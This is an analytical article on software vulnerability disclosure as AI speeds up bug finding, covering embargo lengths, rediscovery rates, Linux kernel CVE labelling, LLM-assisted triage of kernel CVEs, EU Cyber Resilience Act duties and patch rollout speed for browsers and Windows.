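Developers also need somewhere private to write the fix. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, offers temporary private forks, which are copies of a project that only invited people can see. According to GitHub's *Collaborating in a temporary private fork to resolve a repository security vulnerability*, an administrator drafts an advisory, opens a fork from it and invites collaborators. When the fix is ready, the administrator merges all the proposed changes into the public project at once and can then publish the advisory.

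Many projects run automatic tests on every proposed change, which is called continuous integration (CI). GitHub blocks these tests in private forks to keep details of the flaw from leaking. It also doesn't enforce the project's usual main branch protection rules when the administrator merges the fix.

GitHub acknowledged in *Investing in the security advisory experience on GitHub* that maintainers must either merge untested patches or keep a separate private repository. One maintainer replied that the missing tests were "what keeps us from using the feature", and another used separate private repositories for most projects. GitHub is working on a way to run the tests safely but hasn't promised a date, because an outside service or a malicious test script could reveal the flaw. In the meantime, Canonical's *How to apply security patches without the risk of exposing vulnerabilities* tells developers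 to run the tests themselves.

Lost testing matters because a hurried security fix can cause new problems. Kim traced Fragnesia to the Dirty Frag fix, and Qi and colleagues counted 119 CVEs in which a patch introduced a new bug. A private fix usually gets fewer reviewers and fewer tests, though Fragnesia shows that public development doesn't prevent such mistakes.

Projects with their own private infrastructure can avoid part of this drawback. The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) makes BIND, which many networks use to look up internet addresses. ISC said in *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) that it still develops security fixes in a private repository and merges them into the public one right before release.

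ISC also warns paying customers early, so they can install the fix before news of the flaw spreads. According to DNSOPS.JP (2026), customers with a basic support contract get three days' notice, and those with more expensive contracts get five. The fees help fund BIND's development, but every additional person who knows about the flaw could leak it. In 2008, Viro had the same worry about the distributions' private list.

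### How often does somebody else find the same bug?

Secrecy protects users only while no attacker knows about the flaw. The main objection to embargoes is therefore parallel discovery. If several people run similar AI tools on the same program, one of them may find the flaw while the others are waiting for the agreed release date.

In 2017, when the debate was about whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation tried to measure how often someone else finds a secret flaw. They studied 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) reported that the chance of someone else discovering a given flaw and making it public was 5.7% in a year and less than 1% in the first 90 days. On average, a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years.

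In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. In the paper's first version, they had estimated a rate of 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*.

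The two estimates describe different bugs. RAND's came from a group that developed exploits for a living and had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that attract many bug hunters. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept it to themselves. Herr and Ablon (2017) cautioned in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rate depends heavily on the length of time examined.

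Maintainers' reports from 2026 suggest that rediscovery has become much more common, though this evidence is rougher. Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. In a message quoted by Kroah-Hartman, Clemens Lang of Red Hat said that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while they were still under embargo. Kroah-Hartman added that the kernel project received duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix. In the talk *Brace for Upgrades*, Špaček, Lexis and colleagues (2026), who develop BIND and similar programs, listed rediscovery as a risk and noted that embargoes were not holding.

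Duplicate reports may be rarer at OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, than at Samba. A reporter writing as ROI AI had sent OpenStack a dozen AI-assisted reports, and said that OpenStack's security team hadn't called any of them invalid or duplicate. If a third of OpenStack's bugs had two reporters each, a quarter of all reports would repeat an earlier one, and the chance of no repeats among 12 would be about 3%. Either duplicates were rarer there than at Samba, or the team hadn't finished checking. ROI AI also wanted the findings kept private, so it had an interest in duplicates being rare.

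### How long can an embargo hold?

Suppose that other people find a flaw at a steady average rate, with a mean wait of *m* days. The chance that nobody else finds it during an embargo of *T* days is then

*e*<sup>−*T*/*m*</sup>.

If *m* is 30 days, a 90-day embargo holds about 5% of the time, a 14-day embargo 63%, and a seven-day embargo 79%.

The results in the table depend heavily on *m*. The first two rows use the 2017 figures as yearly rates. Bagnall gave no period for Samba's duplicates, so the rows based on "a third" use three possible periods.

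| Assumption about rediscovery | Mean wait (*m*) | 7-day embargo holds | 14-day embargo holds | 90-day embargo holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% in a year (RAND) | 17 years | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 12.7% in a year (Herr and colleagues) | 7 years | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97% |
| A third within 90 days | 222 days | 97% | 94% | 67% |
| A third within 30 days | 74 days | 91% | 83% | 30% |
| Illustrative case | 30 days | 79% | 63% | 5% |
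| A third within 7 days | 17 days | 67% | 44% | 0.5% |

A three-month embargo was a reasonable bet at the 2017 rates, but it is a poor one at any of the rates in the lower rows. A one-week embargo still works more often than not at those rates.

The formula's weakest assumption is that flaws are rediscovered at a steady rate. Chrome's figures imply that at least 6% of its flaws had a second finder within a month of the first disclosure, whereas a steady rate that reached 10.8% in a year would give less than 1% in the first month. People often search the same code at about the same time, perhaps because a new tool or a recent flaw has drawn attention to it. When that happens, even a short embargo is riskier than the formula suggests.

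The formula also gives every flaw the same mean wait. Suppose instead that half of a program's flaws have a mean wait of ten days and the other half 1,000 days. A 90-day embargo would almost never hold for the first half but would hold 91% of the time for the second. A single policy would then be wrong for many flaws, but maintainers would have to guess which kind they had.

Not everyone who finds a flaw is an attacker. If one finder in ten is hostile and the rest report privately, the chance that no attacker finds the flaw in 90 days rises from 5% to 74%, even with *m* at 30 days. Nobody knows the real share of hostile finders. Honest finders can also end an embargo, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag.

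Parallel discovery is a weaker argument for publishing the code early than it seems. In the earlier example, distributions needed seven days to prepare a package. Somebody might find the flaw independently in that time whether the fix was public or private, and either way most users would have nothing to install. If the code were public, people who read commits could find the flaw too. The embargo makes parallel discovery more dangerous only when it delays the update, for example because private work goes slowly or everyone waits for the slowest supplier.

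### The debate on oss-security

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, started a discussion about this problem on 28 April 2026, the day before the Copy Fail announcement. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat a discovery that someone made with a language model and to "give up trying to pretend there's any point" in an embargo.

Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, because a model that can find a flaw for a well-meaning researcher can also find it for a criminal. He wanted maintainers to treat such flaws as already publicly known. He also thought that sending an embargoed flaw to a cloud AI service broke the embargo, because attackers would have a strong reason to break into a service that held many unfixed flaws. A model running on the developer's own computer wouldn't carry this risk.

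Peisach's objection to the kernel's rule, that somebody still has to look for the flaw, applies here too. Lucas Holt, of the small operating system project MidnightBSD, made this point about hobby projects, which fewer people scan. Holt gave the example of a maintainer with a day job who learns of a public flaw at midday and can't start on it until the evening. A release alone took Holt a few hours, on top of writing and testing the patch. Holt didn't expect 90 days' notice but thought a few days would be nice, and wanted anyone who went public to supply a possible patch too.

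A small formula shows when Holt is right. If a program gets *k* searches a day, and each search has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, the mean wait for rediscovery is roughly

*m* = 1/(*kp*).

If people search a popular program for flaws twice a day, and each search has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the mean wait until someone else finds it is ten days. If someone searches an obscure program once every 50 days, the mean wait is 100 days, even with a 50% chance per search. A 14-day embargo would hold 25% of the time for the first program and 87% for the second. An AI tool's discovery of the flaw is evidence that the chance per search, *p*, is high, but it is little evidence about the search rate, *k*, which rises as soon as the report is published.

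Stanley replied that OpenStack was a large project with different problems. It already limited embargoes to 90 days, but handling so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks, and overworked developers were using public AI services to write embargoed fixes. Opening the reports would let more people help. This argument rests on a lack of staff, and it would hold even if no two people ever found the same bug.

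Stanley also passed on three arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep the existing process. The first was that some business contracts forbid AI companies to train on customers' text. The second was that new text took about six months to reach public models, twice as long as OpenStack's longest embargo. The third was that searching with a model takes time and money, so saying that somebody else could repeat the discovery meant only that anyone with enough of both can find any flaw. Shehada and Qian's exploits cost about $1,700 each to build, which supports the third argument for hobbyists but not for serious criminals. Stanley decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, a much milder position than in the opening message.

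Publicity may also discourage reporters. In May, ROI AI complained that OpenStack had made one of its serious findings public, and said it wouldn't have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. ROI AI opposed publicity because it would help attackers, but it still defended the silent fix. In a message quoted by Bachmeyer, it called public vulnerability reports "careless" but considered it reasonable to work on a change in public if the sensitive details were left out.

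### Why the kernel team gives no early warning

The kernel's security team takes no part in coordinating releases. After Copy Fail, Solar Designer asked it to warn linux-distros about the few flaws it expected to become prominent, ideally a week before publication and never more than 14 days. Kroah-Hartman had pointed out that the kernel's CVE team had given Copy Fail a severity score, which the distributions could have noticed. Solar Designer answered that the team had scored 168 flaws that same Saturday. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8.

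Kroah-Hartman said the CVE team couldn't have known that an exploit was about to appear, because reporters don't have to tell it. He turned down the request, saying "we are NOT allowed to notify anyone about anything" ahead of time. He said that if the team warned one group, it would have to tell everyone, and that legal and government agencies had agreed to let it operate only on that condition. According to an LWN article that LinuxBot reposted in *Kroah-Hartman*, team members take part as individuals and can't tell even their employers about a flaw before it is resolved. This has let the team stay independent while its members work under different governments.

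The rule gives no government or company a reason to demand special access, which is an advantage for software used worldwide. It still allows a coordinated release, but that depends on the reporter, who may not know to contact linux-distros, as Xint apparently didn't.

Demi Marie Obenour wished Linux would adopt the security policy of Xen, a program for running virtual machines. The Xen project gives advance notice of vulnerabilities to an approved list of distributors and large operators. Obenour expected that Linux would need many more people to do the same. Linux also has far more flaws to sort, and its CVE team assigns a CVE number to almost any bug fix, so somebody would have to decide which fixes deserved an embargo.

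### Very short embargoes

Fixing a flaw quietly, under a vague commit message, worked when hardly anyone read the commits, and a 90-day embargo worked when hardly anyone else was searching the same code for flaws. AI makes both reading commits and searching code easier.

Finding more flaws with AI also makes reading commits more rewarding, because a larger share of them are security fixes. With the invented detector from earlier, raising that share from 2% to 4% raises precision from 27% to 43%, even though the detector itself hasn't improved. A long embargo also makes the flaw seem less urgent, because the deadline is distant, and the secrecy limits who can help repair it.

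The natural compromise is to keep embargoes but make them very short, and to shorten them further as attackers and defenders speed up. If AI helps developers write a fix and prepare packages in three days instead of 14, the embargo can be shortened to match, which raises the chance that it holds from 63% to 90% when *m* is 30 days.

It is uncertain whether defenders can speed up that much. AI can write a patch quickly, but people still have to review it and test it on every supported version. In May 2026, for example, ISC was sorting reports at more than ten times the usual rate, and Špaček and colleagues put the share of valid ones below 10%. To save time, ISC stopped working out which minor version had introduced each flaw. It also began publishing the tests that reproduce a flaw alongside the advisory, because people could mostly find them with a language model anyway. It still kept the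 fix itself private until release.

### Medical images and substations: the code came first

In two cases from 2026, a project made the code for a security fix public but kept the explanation private. One involved DCMTK, an open-source toolkit that makers of medical imaging systems build into their products. *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* (Agarwal) describes five flaws that an AI-assisted review found in DCMTK. One of them let someone without an account read records of which patients were due for a scan, and when.

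The maintainers confirmed the findings and began committing fixes within a day. The fixes were on the public development branch from 12 May, but the advisory explaining them came seven weeks later. There was still no numbered release, so the advisory could only point hospitals to a snapshot of the source code. Most hospitals can't rebuild an imaging system they have bought, so they had to wait for the manufacturer to update it.

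The second case involved libIEC61850, which handles control messages inside electrical substations. Fixes began to appear publicly on 8 May, 76 days before the advisory and the release came out together on 23 July. The most serious flaw let researchers run their own code on a test system without logging in.

Neither advisory reported any attacks, so the harm is only potential. Still, this order of events has few advantages. Anyone who read the commits could work out the flaws, while the companies whose products contained the code had no warning that the changes were urgent. Under Openwall's usual rule, the first public commit would have ended the embargo.

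Keeping the fixes private would have hidden the exact lines for seven weeks. That might well have worked, since few people were probably searching DCMTK, but the review took less than a week to find the flaws in unfamiliar code. Keeping the fixes private also wouldn't have produced the missing release. Agarwal recommends that when a fix must become public before a release exists, coordinators reconsider the embargo instead of letting it run to the original date. An interim advisory could name the affected versions, and the manufacturers could start their own testing.

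In July 2025, Willis announced that Project Zero would try a different sort of early warning. In the trial, the team would publish a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the supplier and product and gives the report date and 90-day deadline, but no technical details. Willis hoped that companies further down the supply chain would use the warning to prepare for the fix, which would shorten the upstream patch gap. With such a notice, a manufacturer using DCMTK could have reserved time for testing before the advisory appeared.

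Such a notice also shows attackers where to look. This hardly matters for Chrome or Windows, because people already search them constantly and assume they contain undiscovered flaws. For a small library, the notice could raise *k* from almost nothing while most of the 90 days remain. Madhavapeddy's experience with cohttp makes this more worrying than it was in 2025, although the agent in that case knew the type of mistake and the affected code, which a Project Zero notice doesn't reveal. Such notices suit small projects better if the deadline is much shorter.

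### Where coordination still looks workable

Coordination is most promising for a project that can test in private, reach the main suppliers of its software within days and publish installable packages at the same time as the code. BIND comes close to this, and Samba may too. Bagnall said that Samba was carrying on more or less as before, while looking to streamline its process. Many users get such programs from the distributions on linux-distros, which have already shown that they can release quickly.

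How people install the program also matters. Bagnall knew engineers who seemed to spend all their working hours planning OpenStack upgrades, while their own workstations updated curl automatically. Having packages ready on the day of publication can therefore protect many curl users almost immediately. OpenStack operators take much longer to upgrade after publication, and a coordinated release doesn't shorten that delay. Warning them in advance would help, but the list of recipients would soon be too large for the flaw to stay secret.

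Small projects have fewer people to coordinate and fewer strangers searching their code, so keeping a fix private for several days is often a reasonable choice. Their main difficulty is that a maintainer who relies on GitHub's private forks has to run the tests by hand. Automatic tests in those forks would probably help them more than another disclosure policy.

Full coordination looks workable for the Linux kernel only in exceptional cases, because some fixes need public review and nobody could bring together all the companies that ship the kernel. A reporter with a serious, hard-to-find flaw can still ask for the kernel's seven-day delay and use that time to tell the distributions about the flaw, unless AI helped find it.

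## What do defenders lose when a fix is not labelled?

With a coordinated release, administrators get an advisory with the update. If the fix is not labelled, they get only the update and have little reason to hurry. Installing an update usually means restarting a system that people are using, and occasionally breaks something, so many organisations install urgent updates quickly and leave the rest for the next maintenance window.

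Defenders use labels to tell which updates are urgent. With CVE numbers, scanning tools can check for known flaws, and defenders can rank the results by severity score, from 0 to 10. CISA's list of exploited flaws gives more direct guidance. In its entry for Copy Fail, reproduced by CVEFeed (2026), CISA tells organisations to apply the vendor's protections, or to stop using the product if there are none.

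Only organisations that always run the latest kernel can do without labels on security fixes. In July 2026, Jan Schaumann described this approach to kernel updates and two others. Some organisations review every CVE and choose what to install. Most, in Schaumann's experience, wait until a flaw makes "big enough waves" and then update in a panic.

### When nothing marks the fix

Scanners miss a fix that has no CVE. The people who choose which fixes to carry back to older versions can miss it too, as happened with Bad Binder.

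Administrators who install whole updates lose less when a fix isn't labelled. Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for the Linux Kernel* (2026) lists 203 vulnerabilities covered by one kernel update that SUSE, a Linux distributor, released in June 2026. It rates 80% of them low and only 2%, about four, high. An administrator can't install the fixes for those four separately and only has to decide when to install the whole update. If the fix for the most serious flaw isn't labelled, the update still includes it, but the administrator may wait weeks to install the update.

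Old devices are worse off. The kernel's CVE team assigns no numbers to flaws found in versions the developers no longer support, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Marcus Meissner of SUSE quoted a message in which Peter Gutmann mentioned a system still on sale that ran kernel 4.9.337, one of those versions. Gutmann explained that such devices often need special hardware support, so their makers never touch the kernel once it works. A label wouldn't help the owners of these devices much, because they have no update to install.

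### Why the kernel labels so many fixes

The Linux kernel now labels too many fixes rather than too few. Its developers long avoided CVEs because they thought other people often assigned them for inappropriate reasons. In February 2024 they took over assigning them. The kernel documentation calls their CVE team "overly cautious" because it assigns a CVE number to any bug fix it identifies.

The team leaves users to work out which CVEs matter to them, because it doesn't know which parts of the kernel they run or who can reach those parts. It warns that many CVEs will be irrelevant to any one system. It also admits it sometimes overlooks a fix, so a change without a CVE may still matter.

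Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, published these figures when the team reached its 10,000th CVE, a total that includes 254 it had later rejected.

| Year the bug was fixed | CVEs assigned |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 17 |
| 2021 | 732 |
| 2022 | 2,041 |
| 2023 | 1,464 |
| 2024 | 3,069 |
| 2025 | 2,421 |

The years in the table are when the bugs were fixed. The team assigned CVE numbers to many of the older fixes long afterwards, so the table doesn't show how many CVEs the team issued each year. In a post quoted by LWN, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the kernel project went from issuing no CVEs to being the third-largest source of them in 2024 and the largest in 2025.

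The pace rose again in 2026. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026) gives 2,308 Linux CVEs for the first half of the year, or about 13 a day, compared with 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft. Versions in the 6.x series had fixed an average of about 500 CVEs each, and by September the number per version was approaching 2,000, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026). TechSpot (2026) attributes the rise to bugs found with AI. The Linux news site Phoronix, quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), says most are lower-priority flaws, often in old or obscure drivers.

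Gutmann suspected "malicious compliance", meaning that the developers follow the CVE rules in a way that makes the numbers useless. LWN published a defence arguing that the team keeps CVE numbers to a minimum and assigns them only to flaws that pose a possible security risk. Both descriptions can be accurate, because nearly every kernel bug poses a possible risk under a broad enough reading of "possible".

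### One flaw among 168

Copy Fail had a label before its exploit came out. CISA's entry links to a kernel CVE announcement dated 22 April 2026, a week before Theori published the exploit. On 25 April, the CVE team gave severity scores to 168 flaws, including Copy Fail.

Alexander Peslyak, who posts as Solar Designer, went through that day's scores to see whether a distribution could have picked out Copy Fail. He saw "little signal in there". Copy Fail's score of 7.8 didn't stand out, and the reasons given for the score were as obscure as most of the others. An online commenter, wdormann, also thought the CVE had been buried because "everything gets a CVE".

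The scoring system is part of the problem. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle explained in the same discussion that a score of 10 is reserved for flaws that attackers can exploit over the network without logging in. The usual formula gives 7.8 to any flaw that lets an ordinary local user take over a machine without special conditions, whether someone has a reliable exploit or the attack is only theoretical.

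The formula for a detector's precision shows what happens when everything has a label. If a label goes on every fix, urgent or not, then recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f* are both 1, and

precision = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)) = *b*.

A labelled fix is then no more likely to be urgent than one picked at random. If one of the 168 fixes was urgent, the chance is 0.6% either way.

A CVE number is still useful for keeping track of flaws. A scanner can find Copy Fail by its CVE, and a distribution can record that it has shipped the fix. Kroah-Hartman recommends automatically checking whether each CVE's fix changes any files that an organisation builds into its kernel. On a normal system, he says, about 10% of the CVEs remain after this check. At the pace of early 2026, that is roughly nine a week. The check would leave out any fix without a CVE.

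Kroah-Hartman replied to Peslyak that the scores should be the signal, and asked whether people were also ignoring the flaw that scored 9.8. The question is fair, since nobody has shown that the other 167 were harmless. He wrote that the kernel's security team gets reports of local users gaining extra permissions "all the time", and that nothing made this one special until the finder published an exploit.

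But if Xint's account is right, the security team already had Xint's working exploit. The separate CVE team apparently never learned of this and, according to Kroah-Hartman, doesn't follow public mailing lists either.

### Sorting 481 flaws for $192

On 19 and 20 July 2026, the Linux kernel project published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Schaumann (2026) concluded that ranking individual kernel changes was no longer feasible. Schaumann also doubted that a language model would help much if it picked out a dozen urgent flaws one day and another 25 the next.

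The CVE announcements came in a burst because Kroah-Hartman had fallen behind after six weeks of conferences and holidays and spent part of a weekend catching up. The fixes had gone unannounced for weeks. The CVE team reviews its candidates in a public repository, so an attacker could have used that list of likely security fixes while organisations were still waiting for the announcements.

Sultan Alsawaf, of the distributor CIQ, used Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 kernel CVEs published since 1 July, an approach Schaumann had doubted. The models started with the checks that took the least effort.

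| Level | Model | Task | CVEs dropped | CVEs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sonnet 4.6, with Haiku 4.5 for double-checks | Screen the CVEs by their metadata | 214 | 267 |
| 2 | Sonnet | Read the code changes and rate the impact | 204 | 63 |
| 3 | Opus 4.8 | Study the source code for exploitability | 36 | 27 |
| 4 and 5 | Opus | Try to refute each finding, then rank the rest | 18 | 9 |

It cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE. That leaves out Alsawaf's time and some later work, including rewriting the report for the public and checking whether attackers could combine several flaws.

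The models rated none of the 481 as an emergency for everyone, but rated nine as urgent for particular systems. One could let a customer's virtual machine take over the host computer, but only on certain AMD hardware. Another affected an Intel network controller from around 2009 in an unusual configuration. Two applied to computers that serve storage to others over a network. An administrator can check a list of nine in minutes, which is much faster than reading 481 announcements.

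The list also helps answer Gutmann's joke that the batch might contain one security problem and 432 corrected typos. The bugs the models described were real, but many only caused a false warning, required administrator rights, or affected hardware that most people don't have.

Alsawaf warned that a single pass by a model isn't reliable. Later checks overturned two findings that an earlier pass had rated as ways to gain full control, both false alarms, and corrected the reasoning behind a third. The models checked the findings they kept more carefully than those they rejected, so the process was better at removing false alarms than at recovering missed flaws. At the first level, it set aside 44% of the CVEs without reading the code change.

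Some of the reasons for dismissal are also poor. The report describes one flaw in Linux's virtual machine software as real and potentially able to give an attacker more control, then dismisses it as "already fixed upstream". That reason would apply to nearly every flaw in the batch, because the kernel team normally assigns a CVE only after a fix exists, and the administrator still needs to know how quickly to install the fix.

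Nobody ran exploits to check the nine findings or the 472 dismissals. The overall verdict is still plausible, because Shehada and Qian turned 17 of 10,301 kernel CVEs into Android exploits, and at that rate a batch of 481 would contain about one. A better test would be to run the same process on the 168 flaws scored in April, using a model trained before Copy Fail became public, and see whether Copy Fail ranked near the top.

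### Can AI give defenders the warning back?

AI can recover part of what defenders lose, at a price many organisations could afford. At 40 cents each, sorting all the Linux CVEs from the first half of 2026 would have cost about $920. Unlabelled fixes cost more because somebody first has to pick them out of the ordinary commits. Shehada and Qian estimated that a first look at the relevant Linux commits would cost about $450 a month, which is trivial for a distribution and manageable for a medium-sized company.

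People who can judge the models' answers are harder to find. Kroah-Hartman says in his 2026 slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, that even the "best" models are wrong a quarter of the time. A false alarm gives a defender extra checking to do, but a wrong dismissal can leave a system open, and checking hundreds of dismissals by hand would undo the savings. Alsawaf, who works on a kernel team, could question the results, but a hospital or a town council probably couldn't.

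Such organisations can use others' work, as they do when they read an advisory. Alsawaf's report was public, so one $192 run could serve everyone. Thousands of organisations would also waste money if each paid for a model to rediscover what a developer knew but left out of the commit message.

Distributions have the most to gain, because they can act on what they find. Meissner said that SUSE had greatly increased its automation to handle the more than 4,500 kernel CVEs of 2024 and 2025. If a distribution recognises a quiet fix on the day it appears, it can start building a package that day. Its customers have to wait for the package, although they can sometimes turn off the affected part of the kernel.

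Attackers may recognise the fix on the same day, and they don't have to test a package on every supported system. Reading commits therefore shortens the defenders' delay but doesn't guarantee that defenders finish before attackers.

Defenders can't get some information from the code. In April, a model's analysis of the commit might have shown that Copy Fail's fix closed a way to take over a machine, but the commit didn't reveal that Theori had a working exploit and planned to publish it on the 29th.

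### What the EU now requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes some of these warnings compulsory. Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU must notify a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says there must be "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in somebody's system without permission, so this duty doesn't cover a quiet fix for a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.

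| Duty | Who must be told | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of an exploited flaw | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | 11 September 2026 |
| Fuller notification | The same | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | 11 September 2026 |
| Final report | The same | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | 11 September 2026 |
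| Warning about an exploited flaw | Affected users and, where appropriate, all users | No fixed number of hours | 11 September 2026 |
| Description of a fixed flaw | The public | Once the update is available, with a limited right to delay | 11 December 2027 |

The reporting duties began on schedule, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The website for submitting reports was running, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The rest of the Act applies from a later date, given in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed since its adoption, but the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the original 24-hour, 72-hour and 14-day deadlines. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would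 create a single entry point for incident reports required by several EU laws. Governments were still negotiating its cybersecurity provisions in June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union (2026).

Reporting a vulnerability to the authorities doesn't publicly label its fix. A national team normally passes reports on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but in exceptional cases it can wait, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. In still rarer cases, ENISA at first receives only an outline. The European Commission (2026) set out the conditions in a separate regulation. These delays concern sharing between authorities and don't excuse the manufacturer from warning its users.

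The duty to describe fixed flaws is the most relevant to silent fixes. Once an update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, the affected products, the impact, the severity and what users should do. It must also send an advisory with the update and, where technically feasible, keep security updates separate from new features. A permanently silent fix in a commercial product would break these rules.

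A manufacturer may delay publication in "duly justified cases" if it considers the security risks greater than the benefits, but only until users have had "the possibility to apply the relevant patch". The delay must run past the release, because the duty to publish begins only when the update is available. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, so how long users need is open to argument. JetBrains's plan to publish descriptions a few days after its fix might well qualify, while Fortinet's 17 days would be harder to defend, since attackers already had the exploit. As AI gets better at reading patches, a delay protects users less and becomes harder to justify.

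The Act couldn't have led Ivanti to describe the vulnerability in February 2025, because the company had mistaken it for an ordinary bug. The reporting duty would have applied once Ivanti learned of the attacks, even for a product it no longer supported. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the Commission's guidance says that the duty to report continues after support ends.

Kroah-Hartman is too optimistic in expecting the Act to end panic updating. The Act regulates companies that sell products, so an organisation that merely runs Linux on its servers can still wait for a flaw to make the news before updating. Open-source projects that nobody sells are mostly exempt too. Foundations and companies that support such projects may have to report exploited flaws and must have a policy for handling vulnerabilities, but only manufacturers must publish descriptions of fixed flaws.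 A volunteer can therefore still commit a security fix with the message "Tidy up album lookup", and a company that ships the code in a camera or a router will have to find out what the fix repaired before telling its customers.

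## Can updates reach users before exploits do?

A company that has worked out what a fix repairs still has to get the update onto its customers' machines. In the exposure formula, *U* is the time from the fix's publication to the update's installation. For some flaws, AI has cut the time attackers need to develop an exploit to hours, so software makers are now trying to shorten *U*.

### Browsers: faster releases, then a restart

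In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox sample, the median fix was public for 19 days before Mozilla released it. At the time, Mozilla shipped a major version every four weeks and planned one smaller "dot release" in between. In *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, Meehan (2026) told developers that finished fixes could wait weeks under this schedule, and announced a possible dot release in each of the three weeks between major versions. Mozilla can skip any of these dot releases, and fixes must still pass the same checks to be included.

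Firefox has released a major version every two weeks since 1 September. Mozilla explains in *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) that Firefox 152 had needed six dot releases. The faster schedule is harder on the volunteers who help users, because support questions rise by about 30% in the first ten days after a release. Volunteers used to have 18 quieter days before the next major version and now have four. Mozilla acknowledges the risk of burnout and, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2026), calls the change an experiment.

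Chrome switched to a two-week release cycle on 8 September (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*). Google ships security updates weekly and has been piloting two a week. In November, Google released two security updates two days apart, and the second contained 83 fixes (Arntz, 2026, *Google pushes second Chrome update this week*).

If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day and goes into the next release, it waits on average half the time between releases. That is 14 days with a release every four weeks, 3.5 days with one a week, and less than two days with two a week. Testing adds to this wait. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists six critical flaws fixed in Chrome 156, which came out on 20 October. People had reported them between five and 17 days earlier, so the fixes were almost certainly public for no longer than that. Fixes for other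 flaws may wait longer, because critical ones get priority.

The release then takes days or weeks to reach everyone, and users still have to restart the browser. Google says it takes one or two days to go from sorting a bug report to releasing the fix, so many people now take longer to restart than Google takes to release the fix. For someone who leaves Chrome open for two weeks, going from one security release a week to two saves less than two days.

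On Macs, Chrome now restarts by itself if an update is pending and no windows are open. As of July, Google was also developing "dynamic patching", which would replace the browser's background processes one at a time while it runs and remove the need for a full restart in most cases.

### Windows and company networks

Attackers can start building an exploit from a Windows update on the day Microsoft releases it, and Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits in hours. Xiao and colleagues used the timetable of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, as an example of fairly fast patching. An update typically takes seven days to go out to 90% of enrolled devices, and Autopatch doesn't force a restart until day 11.

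Microsoft has since removed some of that wait. A "hotpatch" takes effect without a restart, and Autopatch has used hotpatches by default on eligible devices since May 2026. *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026) cites four companies, with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each, that reported reaching 90% in half the time. That is encouraging, but Microsoft picked the companies. Older versions of Windows don't qualify, and devices still need an occasional larger "baseline" update that requires a restart.

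Microsoft also wants administrators to install updates faster. Petri's *Microsoft Urges Faster Windows Update Deployment As AI Accelerates Cyberattacks* quotes its new advice to hold an update back for less than three days, then set a deadline of at most one day and a grace period of at most two, for a total of less than six days. Microsoft now labels a device "exposed" after three days without the update and "critical" after seven, and admits that the shorter limits can disrupt work. Organisations often delay updates because they fear that one will break something. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes a partial solution that lets customers reverse one faulty change without removing the whole update.

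Many organisations are much slower than Autopatch. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the company devices in one sample had installed an update two weeks after its release. Verizon's 2026 data breach report has firmer figures, which cover flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days.

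*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the report. Each instance is one listed flaw on one system. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, and about 9% had no prospect of being closed soon. A CISA listing is about the clearest warning a defender can get, so labelling a fix doesn't by itself make people install it quickly.

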